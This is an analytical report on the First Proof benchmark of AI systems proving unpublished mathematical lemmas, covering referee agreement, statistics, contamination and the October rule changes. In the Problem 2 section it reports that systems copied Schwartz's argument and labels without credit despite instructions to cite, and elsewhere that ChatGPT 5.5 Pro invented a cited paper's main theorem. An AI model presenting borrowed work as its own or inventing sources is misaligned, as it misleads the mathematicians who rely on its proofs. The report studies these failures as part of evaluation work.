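Abouzaid and colleagues published each referee's recommendation but no statistic on how much the referees agreed. Agreement can be calculated from the list compiled by Jiang and colleagues, which contains 83 pairs of recommendations for the same proof. The two referees chose the same grade in 68 pairs (82%) and agreed on whether the proof should pass in 81 (98%). The two disagreements about passing both come from the single dissent on 7B.

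Agreement about passing was so high partly because few submissions were borderline. The editors rejected 19 submissions outright and gave only three a verdict of major revisions. Many of the rejected proofs proved the wrong statement, relied on an invented source or stopped before the difficult part, and no reasonable referee would have passed them. If future systems produce fewer such proofs, more of the grading will concern gaps that an expert may or may not be able to fill, and agreement could fall even if the referees are just as careful. The 83 pairs are also not independent, since the same people usually graded several answers to a problem.

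Agreement between referees does not settle a question if they all made the same assumption about it. In 3A, all three accepted a partial answer. This counts as perfect agreement in the calculation, but 3A is still the most debatable pass in the batch.

### AI checking compared with the referees

ProofCouncil's own critic also assessed nine submissions. Schmitt and colleagues describe two notable disagreements between the critic and the referees. The critic accepted 8A, which the referees rejected, and it rejected every draft for Problem 3, including the one that passed. Schmitt and colleagues mention no other such disagreement, so the critic probably agreed with the referees on the remaining seven.

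The error on 8A is more serious. The critic accepted an unsupported claim about the literature, even though it had web access and could have looked up both references. To find out what it would have taken to notice the gap, Schmitt and colleagues gave 8A to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro again in three stages. With only the submission, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions, a passing grade. After seeing the contributors' proof, it recognised that the gap was substantial and recommended major revisions. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that nobody had proved the central claim and that the cited papers did not support it.

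The second stage is the most informative because the model had material similar to the referees', who could also compare the submission with the contributors' proof. Like two of the three referees, it recommended major revisions. Its agreement at the third stage is weak evidence because it had read the answer by then. This was a single case, which the team chose because the critic had failed on it. It suggests that an AI checker judges better with a reference proof than without one, though the mathematicians who most need a checker are working on problems that have no reference proof.

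The disagreement over 3A is harder to count as an error. The question was for which values of p the inequality holds, and the drafts did not fully answer it. A critic that reads the question literally should reject them. The referees knew that the contributors had only a partial answer themselves, but the critic did not have this information. Without it, a grader cannot tell an incomplete solution from the best known result.

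The broader test by Barkallah and colleagues supports the same conclusion as the case of 8A. They told GPT-5.5 to look up cited definitions, check that the proof used every cited result correctly, and search for counterexamples. These instructions address the faults that made 4C, 5C and 8A fail. They also blocked First Proof's website and GitHub so that the model could not find the referees' reports. The model still missed many of the errors that the referees had found. Repeated runs of the simpler method hardly helped, which suggests that the model kept missing the same errors. As of June 2026, such a checker could have warned the referees about many faulty proofs, but it could not have replaced them.

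### Recounting the passes

The rules were lenient about citations and unclear about partial answers, so the table below shows how the scores change under other rules. The first row gives the published result, and the other rows apply different pass marks to the same verdicts and reports.

| What counts as a pass | A | B | C | D | Problems with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless or minor revisions, as published | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
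| As published, without the partial answer 3A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Essentially flawless only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Major revisions as well | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| As published, but any citation problem disqualifies | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row uses Abouzaid and colleagues' summary of the citation problems that referees reported. The summary marks submissions that omitted a relevant work, had a wrong citation, or both. Only six of the 17 passing submissions have no mark: 1A, 6B and the four answers to Problem 7. If only these six count, ProofCouncil falls from six passes to two, the UCLA harness from five to two and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro from five to one, while Momus keeps its single pass.

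These numbers are approximate. For example, 7B has no mark against it, although its use of citations was potentially misleading according to the written summary. If that counted, system B would have one pass. The marks also do not measure how serious a problem was. Submission 2A reused another mathematician's argument without credit, in places line by line, while in 5A the referees mainly wanted a reference moved to where the proof needs it. Under the stricter rule both fail, and 7B, which the referees considered unpublishable, passes. A blanket rule on citations would have been a worse test of mathematical ability than the rule the editors chose, but the recount shows that few of the passing proofs met ordinary standards of scholarship.

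The systems' ranking is less stable than it appears from the published scores. If 3A is excluded, systems A, B and C tie at five passes each, though ProofCouncil had one fewer submission. Momus is last or tied for last under every rule, but timeouts corrupted parts of its run.

### What six out of ten can support

Even with perfect grading, ten problems give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If a system passes on a fraction q of n problems, the interval runs between the two values of

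[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With q = 0.6 and n = 10, the centre is about 0.57 and the distance to either end is about 0.26. ProofCouncil's six passes are therefore compatible with a long-run success rate of anywhere from 31% to 83%. If Problem 6 is left out, six of nine gives 35% to 88%. Five out of ten, the score of systems B and C, gives 24% to 76%.

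Because the systems attempted the same problems, comparing their results problem by problem is fairer than comparing these intervals. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both submitted answers to nine problems. Their pass-or-fail verdicts differ only on Problems 3 and 5, both of which ProofCouncil passed. If the systems were equally good and each difference were a coin toss, one of them would win both half the time, so the batch offers very little statistical evidence that the harness is better than the model alone. The proof in 5A is more persuasive evidence, because the referees could see what ProofCouncil had done that system C had not. ProofCouncil also won all five of the problems on which its results differ from Momus's. By chance, one system or the other would win all five about once in 16 times.

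The Wilson interval also assumes that the ten problems are independent random draws from some larger collection, and that the system has the same chance of success on each. First Proof's problems were not drawn at random, because the editors had screened and balanced them. No list exists of the problems that could have been included, so it is unclear what larger collection the range of 31% to 83% would describe.

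ProofCouncil might do better on a mathematician's everyday lemmas than on this batch, because standard methods probably settle many of those lemmas and the editors tried to exclude such problems. A system that proves six in ten of First Proof's problems could still do far worse on open problems. The contributors had already found a proof of at most eight pages for each problem in the batch, though the one for Problem 3 covered only part of the range, whereas nobody knows whether an open problem has a short proof.

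The interval also treats the verdicts as certain, although one of ProofCouncil's six passes depends on how much of an answer the referees should require. It does not separate luck in the choice of problems from luck in the run. ProofCouncil ran once, and a second run on the same ten problems might have found a proof for Problem 10 or missed the one for Problem 5. Repeating the runs would have measured luck in the run, but each repeat would have cost about $3,200 for ProofCouncil and given the referees another set of proofs to read.

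## What keeping the proofs unpublished prevented, and what it did not

First Proof used unpublished proofs so that no system could look up an answer, which would make a correct proof the system's own work. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The contributor's proof had never been public, so no model had met it in training or could find it online.
2. The problem did not leak before the main test, in particular through the preliminary AI test in April.
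3. No published proof was close enough to make the problem routine.

The editors had to trust the contributors and the AI companies to keep the proofs and problems secret. Specialists can check for themselves whether a published proof was close, and for Problem 2 one plainly was.

### Trust in the contributors

Castelvecchi reported that the questions had never appeared in the literature or on the internet, and that the problems were absent from the training data. First Proof's rules required only the proofs to be unpublished, and nobody outside the companies can search a model's training data. The main evidence that the models had not seen them is the contributors' word that they had never made the proofs public.

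People besides the 17 contributors knew the proofs. Problem 7 comes from a paper that Sucharit Sarkar is writing with Robert Lipshitz and Lenhard Ng, and Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli wrote the solution to Problem 10 with Zhiyuan Yang. Each proof also went to an expert referee in the spring. Abouzaid and colleagues do not say whether these coauthors and referees made the same promises about AI systems as the contributors. Some proofs had also had more time to circulate than others. Larry Guth's Problem 4 comes from an unpublished paper he worked on as a postdoc, while the contributors of Problem 5 finished their proof only in January.

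The submissions provide a rough check for leaks, because a system that had seen a contributor's proof would probably have reproduced some of it. On Problem 4, no system found Guth's main idea. On Problem 3, ProofCouncil missed the central connection in the contributors' proof. Problem 6 looks more suspicious, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro followed the contributors' general strategy, but rediscovery seems more likely than a leak. The contributors, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, show that either the one vertex whose weight is below its degree cannot be split, or the tree has a leaf of weight one, which cannot be split either. A solver could plausibly reach this division into cases independently, and the referees reported none of the copied terms and labels that they found in Problem 2.

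### Trust in the AI companies

The contributors sent their problems through OpenRouter to the companies' servers under a promise of zero data retention, but they could not check whether the companies deleted the problems.

Breaking the promise of zero data retention would have been less useful in April than in February, when OpenAI's internal model was still in training as it worked on the problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro already existed by the preliminary AI test, since the editors considered using it and decided against it. Queries sent in the last week of April could therefore have reached the model only through a later update. OpenAI could also have adjusted its prompt, but the prompt it supplied contains no hint about any of the problems. The academic teams had until late May to change their harnesses, but they had no access to the companies' records. Zero data retention therefore mattered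 little in this batch. The contributors' discretion mattered more, because any system that could search could have found a proof posted on a website in May.

### Problem 2 and the paper Möbius band

If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. The shorter the strip is for its width, the harder this becomes. In 1977, Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the limiting length for a strip of width 1 is √3. Richard Schwartz worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

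For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a strip divided into triangles, each with one side along the strip's edge and two sides crossing the strip. When the band is placed in space, every triangle must become shorter along the edge and longer on the two crossing sides. The published theorem does not cover such a band because it is about paper, which bends without stretching.

Schwartz's proof still carries over, because the changes in length all help the argument. He first uses a variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result from topology, to find two straight segments A and B that cross the strip. Their images in space lie in one plane, at right angles, and do not cross. So one image, say B's, lies entirely on one side of the line through A's image. Both images are longer than the original segments.

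Schwartz's outline leaves the final comparison to the reader, but it takes only a few lines. Let β be the length of the strip, and let the top end of A lie a distance s further along than its bottom end, so that A has length √(1 + s²). Cutting the band along A gives a trapezoid whose parallel sides have lengths β + s and β − s. In space, each of these sides becomes a shorter path between the two ends of A's image. One of the paths must also pass through the far end of B's image, which is more than 1 away from the line through A's image. A path that joins the ends of a segment of length L and makes a detour to a point at height h has length at least √(L² + 4h²). If the side of length β + s makes the detour, then

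β + s > √(5 + s²) and β − s > √(1 + s²).

(If the other side makes the detour, s changes sign.) So β is greater than both √(5 + s²) − s and √(1 + s²) + s. As s grows, the first falls and the second rises. They meet at s = 1/√3, where both equal √3, so β is greater than √3 for every s.

With real paper, the lengths stay the same instead of changing in a helpful direction, and the same comparison works. Schwartz had therefore ruled out quoting his theorem but left his proof easy to reuse, as his own estimate of the difficulty implied.

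According to Abouzaid and colleagues, all four systems followed the outline of Schwartz's paper. Momus applied the published theorem to maps it does not cover, a shortcut Schwartz had tried to block, and the referees rejected its proof. The other three adapted the paper's argument and passed. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness kept Schwartz's labels (B, T, D and H) without citing the paper, and ProofCouncil also kept the terms "T-patterns" and "bends". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the second half of its proof and did not acknowledge that the first half followed it closely.

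The second half, which shows that lengths just above √3 are possible, contained more original work. ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles. This construction surprised the referees, and it impressed them once they had worked through it without a figure. The UCLA harness instead used a long calculation to approximate a known smooth band with triangles.

The shared labels leave little doubt that the models had access to Schwartz's text, either from training or by fetching it during the run. The organisers had worried about this kind of contamination since February. The editors accepted the problem anyway, and Schwartz explained in a pre-registered statement what a pass would mean. Recognising that a paper is relevant and adapting its proof to a different kind of map takes some mathematical skill, and Momus failed at it. But the missing credit makes the measurement harder to interpret,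 because a reader who does not know Schwartz's paper would take the first half of ProofCouncil's proof for a new idea. Moskowitz reports that all the systems had been told to cite their sources.

### Problem 1 and Turetsky's work

The evidence in Problem 1 is weaker. Dariusz Kalociński and Theodore Slaman answered their question about definable symmetries with a variation on the rational numbers under addition. They said in their statement that its novelty was avoiding the standard diagonal methods, which build a structure while controlling what can be defined in it.

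The referees of submissions 1B and 1C knew of similar arguments in Turetsky's *Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure* and two later papers, none of which either submission cited. One referee wrote that the omission was serious if the system knew Turetsky's work, which they thought reasonably likely because the paper's title and the problem share keywords. But the shared keywords show only that a search would have found the paper, and nobody reported copied notation. The referees flagged no missing citation in ProofCouncil's 1A, which was built on the same model as 1B and 1C and used ideas very similar to those in the contributors' unpublished proof.

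Schwartz knew about the closely related proof and disclosed it. Kalociński and Slaman do not mention Turetsky in their statement, and a referee pointed out how much Turetsky's work would help an expert. Contributors could be honest about their own proof and still overlook a closely related one in the literature. The models in the preliminary AI test might also have missed it, since they apparently could not search the web.

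### Retrieving, adapting and finding a new argument

Keeping the proofs unpublished prevents a model from retrieving the complete answer. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a case from October 2025, when OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. There was no such paper to find for First Proof's second batch, and when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to cite one for Problem 4, it invented the paper's main theorem.

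Much ordinary mathematics falls between retrieving an answer and discovering an argument. Adamczewski and Bloom credit Terence Tao with describing contamination as a spectrum. A model at one end reproduces a solution from its training data, while a model closer to the other end applies or recombines known techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls. For the seven problems that at least one system passed, the table gives a rough position on this spectrum.

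| Problem | Closest earlier work | Passing proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published arguments by Turetsky and others | 1A resembles the contributors' proof; 1B and 1C resemble published ones |
| 2 | Schwartz's published proof | All three adapt it; 2A adds a surprising construction |
| 3 | Published proof for p = 1/n | 3A adds a new family of values |
| 5 | Published tools and a proof of existence | 5A uses a method the contributors had thought unsuitable |
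| 6 | Little literature, according to the contributors | 6C follows the contributors' general strategy |
| 7 | Similar complexes, but a new definition | All four find counterexamples |
| 9 | Lentfer's doctoral work and other known tools | Three different answers, none of them the contributors' |

Problem 9 is good evidence that the systems did more than retrieve, because a leaked solution is unlikely to have led three of them to three different correct answers, none of which matched the contributors'. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer asked what certain whole-number coefficients count, so a solver had to find a collection of objects and prove that the numbers match. ProofCouncil used ordered set partitions, which are ways of dividing a set into groups and putting the groups in order. The referees found this simpler than the contributors' answer, though more contrived. The UCLA harness counted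 pairs of a permutation and a partition that had little to do with each other, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro counted triples made of two integers and an ordered set partition.

The AI systems still used published mathematics. One lemma in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof relied on Lentfer's earlier work without citing it. The UCLA harness apparently missed a paper by Rhodes and Wilson that would have shortened its proof.

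For Problem 5, Jonathan Mattingly noted in his statement that Bounebache and Zambotti had written in a 2011 paper that one standard property, which would have helped settle the question, seemed out of reach. ProofCouncil nevertheless made a classical approach work.

Having a similar proof to work from also did not guarantee success, since no system managed to adapt the published argument about groups to Problem 10. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Yang adapted that argument themselves, and Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov built on an earlier proof for Problem 3, so a rule against adaptations would have disqualified some of the contributors too.

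Lauren Williams's impression that the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature still deserves weight. Abouzaid and colleagues also observed that systems did best on problems structurally similar to known results. If so, the scores partly measure how much useful material had already been published. But ten problems are too few to establish the pattern, and Problem 7, like Problem 10, is an exception, since every system solved it despite its new definition.

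Most of the passes remain if the doubtful cases are excluded. Without the three adaptations on Problem 2 and submissions 1B and 1C, ProofCouncil would have five passes, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have three each, and Momus would still have its only pass.

### Why the score is not a success rate for research lemmas

In the paper on the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues described their questions as samples from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians were working on. That description was already generous, given the five-page limit on proofs. It fits the second batch less well, because the editors looked for problems that standard approaches and current models could not solve.

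Such a filter lowers the expected score. Suppose the models used for screening can solve 40% of the lemmas that come up in mathematicians' work, and a stronger system can solve all of those and half of the rest. The stronger system would solve 70% of all such lemmas (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but only 50% of the lemmas in a benchmark limited to those the screening models couldn't solve.

Nobody can make this correction for First Proof, because the proportion of lemmas the filter would remove is unknown. The preliminary AI test removed only two candidates, but the contributors had been asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, so they presumably didn't submit many easier lemmas. Each problem also needed a short, clear statement, and its contributor had to have a proof of at most eight pages. These requirements may have raised the score. The ten problems were probably harder for AI than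 other lemmas with similarly short proofs, but they may have been easier than what mathematicians try to prove in general.

The effect of screening also depends on how many attempts the models get and how long they reason. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 research-level questions with known answers, compiled by 49 mathematicians. After five models had made one attempt each, 41 questions remained unsolved. After 20 runs each with three of those models, 16 remained, and after three runs with two models that spend longer reasoning, two remained. So models available at the time could solve 39 of the 41 questions left after the first stage.

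First Proof's preliminary test was a fairly light screen of this kind because it had a 30-minute limit and didn't include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. If the editors had been able to use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and had dropped every problem it solved, it would probably have scored close to zero on the rest, apart from differences between runs. Its five passes therefore partly reflect how much better it was, with more time, than the models the contributors had used in April. A stricter screen would have lowered the score without any change in the systems' mathematical ability.

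### Other safeguards and their costs

FrontierMath keeps its problems secret so that the same test can be used to compare models over time. In their February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues describe it as several hundred problems, of which only 12 were public. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to some of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI held them all. Outsiders cannot inspect the unpublished problems and have to trust whoever holds the answers. IMProofBench also keeps its problems private, and it needs experts to grade the answers because it asks for full proofs.

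Problems are also hard to keep secret when the models run on a company's servers, because testing them means sending the company the questions. First Proof's main run sent all ten problems to OpenAI through a model that had not been available with zero data retention in April. OpenAI may therefore have kept copies, so the problems might not have stayed secret even if First Proof had published nothing.

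RealMath instead collects theorems automatically from papers posted after a model's training data ends, and its makers intend to refresh it regularly. This is much easier than asking mathematicians for unpublished work, and everybody can see the questions. But the answers are public too, so a model with web access could find the paper. Using recent papers also doesn't rule out older proofs that are close to the new one, which was the difficulty with Problem 2. Because RealMath grades short answers automatically, it favours fields such as probability and statistics, where theorems often produce a formula or a number.

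A benchmark of open problems does not depend on anyone's secrecy, because no complete solution exists. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems listed as open on his website, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a computer can check the result without referees. The models have no internet access but can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

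A hard test that uses open problems can do little to distinguish between systems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and that four other models resolved none. First Proof's problems had known solutions, so a failure at least showed that a system had missed a solution that a person had found. On an open problem, a failure may mean only that the problem is extremely hard. The Lean requirement also excludes problems that are hard to state formally, and a system may have a correct argument that it cannot formalise.

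Solving an open problem does not always take new ideas either. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. This is much the same objection as the one to Problem 2, except that here nobody had yet made the modification. The supply of open problems is also shrinking. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them in October. A problem can no longer serve as an open one once such a result is public.

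Adamczewski and Bloom think the main advantage of First Proof's approach is that every problem is guaranteed to be solvable and of known difficulty. (Problem 3, for which the contributors had only a partial answer, is an exception.) The disadvantages they see are that there are few problems, that the problems may be too easy for current systems, and that the grading must be repeated for every new entrant.

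### Once the batch was public

Publishing the full record on 10 June let readers check the verdicts but ended the batch's use as an uncontaminated test. Later models may be trained on the proofs, and current ones can find them with a search. Disabling web access prevents only the search. The systems' developers can also read the answers and may adjust their harnesses to the faults the referees described.

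Castelvecchi expected companies to try the problems informally anyway. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on system B, ran the problems again from 13 to 17 September with a new harness, Ansatz, whose workers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They turned off web search and kept material containing the answers out of the solving sessions. Ansatz recorded complete solutions to nine problems and a partial answer to Problem 3, which the team also counted as a pass. The nine included Problems 4, 8 and 10, which no system had solved in June.

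The ten passes are not directly comparable with ProofCouncil's six. The proofs were accepted by an AI verifier rather than a panel of specialists. The runs used at least 922 million tokens, and on Problem 4 the operators intervened to make the system consult a model about its overall approach before continuing. Banning web searches also does not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the published proofs in training. A simpler system called Plain passed only four problems in the same comparison, which is weak evidence against straightforward recall. The improvement may be mostly genuine, but the rerun cannot separate better mathematics from more computing, easier grading and prior exposure.

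The published batch is still useful for other purposes, such as testing automatic graders, but such tests also need precautions. When Barkallah and colleagues ran their grading test, they checked which websites the models had visited, in case one had found the referees' reports.

Each new batch therefore needs new problems, and the organisers estimated in February that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few suitable ones a year. For the autumn test described in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they had to ask mathematicians for new unpublished proofs and recruit about 30 referees again.

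## How the third batch revised the procedure, August to October 2026

A less formal experiment, open to the public, accompanied the June benchmark and used a separate, smaller set of problems. Abouzaid and colleagues planned to release two problems on 17 June and their solutions a week later, then several more problems in the following weeks. People could use any AI system and discuss their attempts on a Zulip message board hosted by the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University.

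As in February, the organisers asked for complete transcripts showing what people had contributed. This time they also asked for the number or cost of the tokens used, but they did not plan to verify autonomy or grade the proofs, so there could be no official score. The transcripts could at most show how much a person's prompting adds to a public model, which the formal benchmark leaves out by design. First Proof now lists the experiment as past, and its October announcement reports no results from it.

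### What the third batch kept

Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems in August and September, referees checked the human proofs, and the editors chose ten problems. Between 2 and 5 October, First Proof ran five systems, giving each 24 hours and one attempt at each problem. Thirty referees met at ICARM on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymised proofs, with two or three referees per submission. First Proof published the results and the full record on 14 October.

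Anthropic and OpenAI again gave unrestricted donations, and this time both had a system in the test. Other backers included DARPA (the American military's research agency) and Google.org (Google's charitable arm).

The limit on the contributors' proofs rose to 12 pages, from eight in June and five in February. First Proof gives no reason. The most likely reason is that the systems had improved. At least one of them had received a passing grade on seven of the ten June problems, and a test that the best systems nearly complete cannot show which of them is better. A higher limit also makes the problems a little more representative, because many research lemmas need more than eight pages. It does not guarantee harder problems, though, because proofs within the June limit had taken anywhere from a few hours to several months.

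### Three scores instead of one grade

In June, a grade of "minor revisions" could mean either poor citations or a small mathematical gap. In October, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, according to Jiang and colleagues, and a submission counted as correct if its scores averaged at least 0.5. This threshold still allows minor errors that are easy to correct, as *From Solvers to Research* notes, so it is similar to the old pass mark.

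First Proof does not say why it separated the scores, but it may have been responding to the June grading, when the editors' rule kept two systems from failing even though they had followed Richard Schwartz's proof about Möbius bands, down to his labels, without citing it. With separate scores, referees can give such a proof full marks for correctness and a low mark for attribution.

Averaging also leaves the editors less discretion over correctness than they had in June. It is unclear whether they wanted to give up that discretion or found numbers more convenient. Averaging gives a lone dissenter more power. If two referees give a proof 1 and the third gives it −1, the average is 1/3 and the proof fails. By contrast, submission 7B passed in June by two votes to one.

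### Why a blank now beats a wrong proof

First Proof says the negative scores are meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. Blank submissions and openly partial results score 0 for correctness, while a wrong proof can score below 0.

In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof instead of a blank, since both failed, and referees had to read the bad proof. First Proof does not link the new rule to this workload, but a link seems likely.

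The incentive is easy to work out in a simplified case. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −w, and the system thinks its proof is correct with probability p. Its expected score from submitting is

p − (1 − p)w,

which is more than 0 when p is greater than w/(1 + w). If a wrong proof costs a full point, the system should submit only when it thinks the proof is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong proof costs half a point, a probability above 1/3 is enough. With no penalty, as in June, any chance of success is worth taking.

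On the problem that Jiang and colleagues call "geodesic boundaries", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.67, which counted as correct. ProofCouncil's answer scored below 0.5 and did not count as correct. Anthropic's Siege, a set of proof-writing instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing and received 0. Three referees could reach an average of 0.67 in several ways, such as two full marks and a zero, so readers still have to check the referees' reports to see how far they disagreed.

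Siege submitted proofs for five of the ten problems, and three were correct. It left the other five (3, 4, 8, 9 and 10) blank, which spared the referees 10 to 15 reports. At least one other system solved each of those five, but nobody graded what Siege might have submitted, so it is hard to say whether leaving them blank was the right choice.

Humanize, a harness running Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, answered every problem and got none right. A penalty helps only if a system can recognise its own bad proofs, and in June even ProofCouncil's critic had accepted a proof that the referees rejected.

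The October rule that an acknowledged partial result scores 0 would also have changed one June verdict. ProofCouncil received a pass on Problem 3 for an incomplete answer, partly because the contributors had no complete answer either. *From Solvers to Research* states that the October contributors all had complete solutions, but it says the same of the June contributors.

### The October results

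The headline results count only correct proofs, so the negative scores do not affect them. The last column of the table therefore gives the number of submissions that scored below the pass mark. A score below 0.5 does not always mean a false proof, since an admitted partial result also scores that low.

| System | Developer | Models | Correct | Submitted, below the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
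| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Humanize | Zhengyang Zhang's team | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 |

Siege ranks fourth by correct proofs but second by fewest failed submissions. A mathematician who has to check every proof might care more about the second ranking. If First Proof wants developers to build systems that hold back bad proofs, publicising both numbers would help.

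Together, the systems solved all ten problems. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, and Humanize's cost about $2,000 but solved none. First Proof concludes that more computing can significantly improve on a single query to Astra, but may be too expensive for some mathematicians.

MerLean, a harness that called GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model, solved three fewer problems than Astra did with one call per problem, which suggests that not every harness helps.

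The evidence that ProofCouncil is better than plain Astra is also weaker than their scores of nine and seven suggest. Their results differ on four problems. ProofCouncil alone passed on "flow entropy", "Tyurin mirrors" and "Darcy minimax", and Astra alone passed on "geodesic boundaries". If each difference were a coin toss, a split of three to one or wider, in either direction, would happen five times in eight. The comparison is less controlled than it was in June, when ProofCouncil's author and critic used the same model as OpenAI's entry. This time ProofCouncil also had GPT-6 Astra Pro.

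Extra computing sometimes helps little, as it did on the problem "Geodesic boundaries". Jiang and colleagues also ran their harness, Ansatz, on the October problems using GPT-6 Astra. Ansatz used about 83 million tokens on this problem without producing a proof that its AI verifier accepted, although a proof from a single call to Astra had passed First Proof's referees. Astra had web search in First Proof's run, while Ansatz had no web access, so the difference may be due to search as well as luck.

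The attribution scores also partly reflect web search, which was switched on for ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean but not for the other two systems. Even with search, only four of Astra's ten proofs had adequate citations, against seven of ProofCouncil's, so at least three of Astra's seven correct proofs had inadequate ones. First Proof's claim that leading models cite substantially better than before is plausible, but nobody can measure the improvement exactly because the June referees recorded citation faults without scoring them.

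The exposition scores varied even within one system. ProofCouncil received full marks for four submissions and a negative average for about a third of all its submissions. The single grade used in June would have made this variation harder to see.

First Proof takes Humanize's failure as a sign that open-weight models trail closed ones in research mathematics by much more than the roughly four months that Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May. Its reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind. The gap is probably real, given ten failures out of ten, but its size is less certain because First Proof tested only one open-weight model, Kimi K3, in one harness, Humanize. It did not test Kimi K3 with a simple prompt or run a closed model inside Humanize, so the harness may have caused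 some of the failures.

### What "two more" means

First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each "answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch". This matches the published verdicts for OpenAI, which had five correct answers in June and seven in October. For ProofCouncil, the verdicts show a gain of three, from six of nine submissions in June to nine of ten in October. A gain of two would imply seven correct answers in June, and the seventh is presumably Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil had no submission.

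Part of the gain surely comes from better models. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October, and ProofCouncil had replaced most of its models by then. But the problems were also new, and nobody has shown that the two sets were equally hard. The longer page limit may have made the October set harder, in which case the scores understate the improvement. If the October problems were easier overall, the scores overstate it.

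The grading scale also changed. An editors' verdict of minor revisions and a referees' average of 0.5 will give the same result on most proofs, but they can differ on borderline ones, which can change a system's total by a problem or two. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate for these reasons.

With ten problems, chance alone could produce a gain of two. The Wilson formula applied earlier to the June scores gives a range of 40% to 89% for the long-run success rate behind a score of seven out of ten, which mostly overlaps with the range for five out of ten.

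First Proof could have distinguished the effect of better models from that of easier problems by running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro again on the October set. The model's June run had cost only $117, though the referees would have had up to ten more proofs to read. Running GPT-6 Astra on the June problems would be a weaker check, because the answers have been public since 10 June.

### The fourth batch

First Proof plans to run its next batch in the first half of January 2027, testing open-weight and closed systems separately because the gap between them is now so large. It also wants to find out how the open-weight systems fail. The October announcement does not name any entrants or specify whether the two groups will receive the same problems.

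Different, easier problems would make sense for that purpose. When a system fails on everything, it is hard to tell which parts of a proof it can manage, and an easier set would produce both successes and failures to compare. However, open and closed models could not be compared directly unless at least a few problems appeared in both tests.
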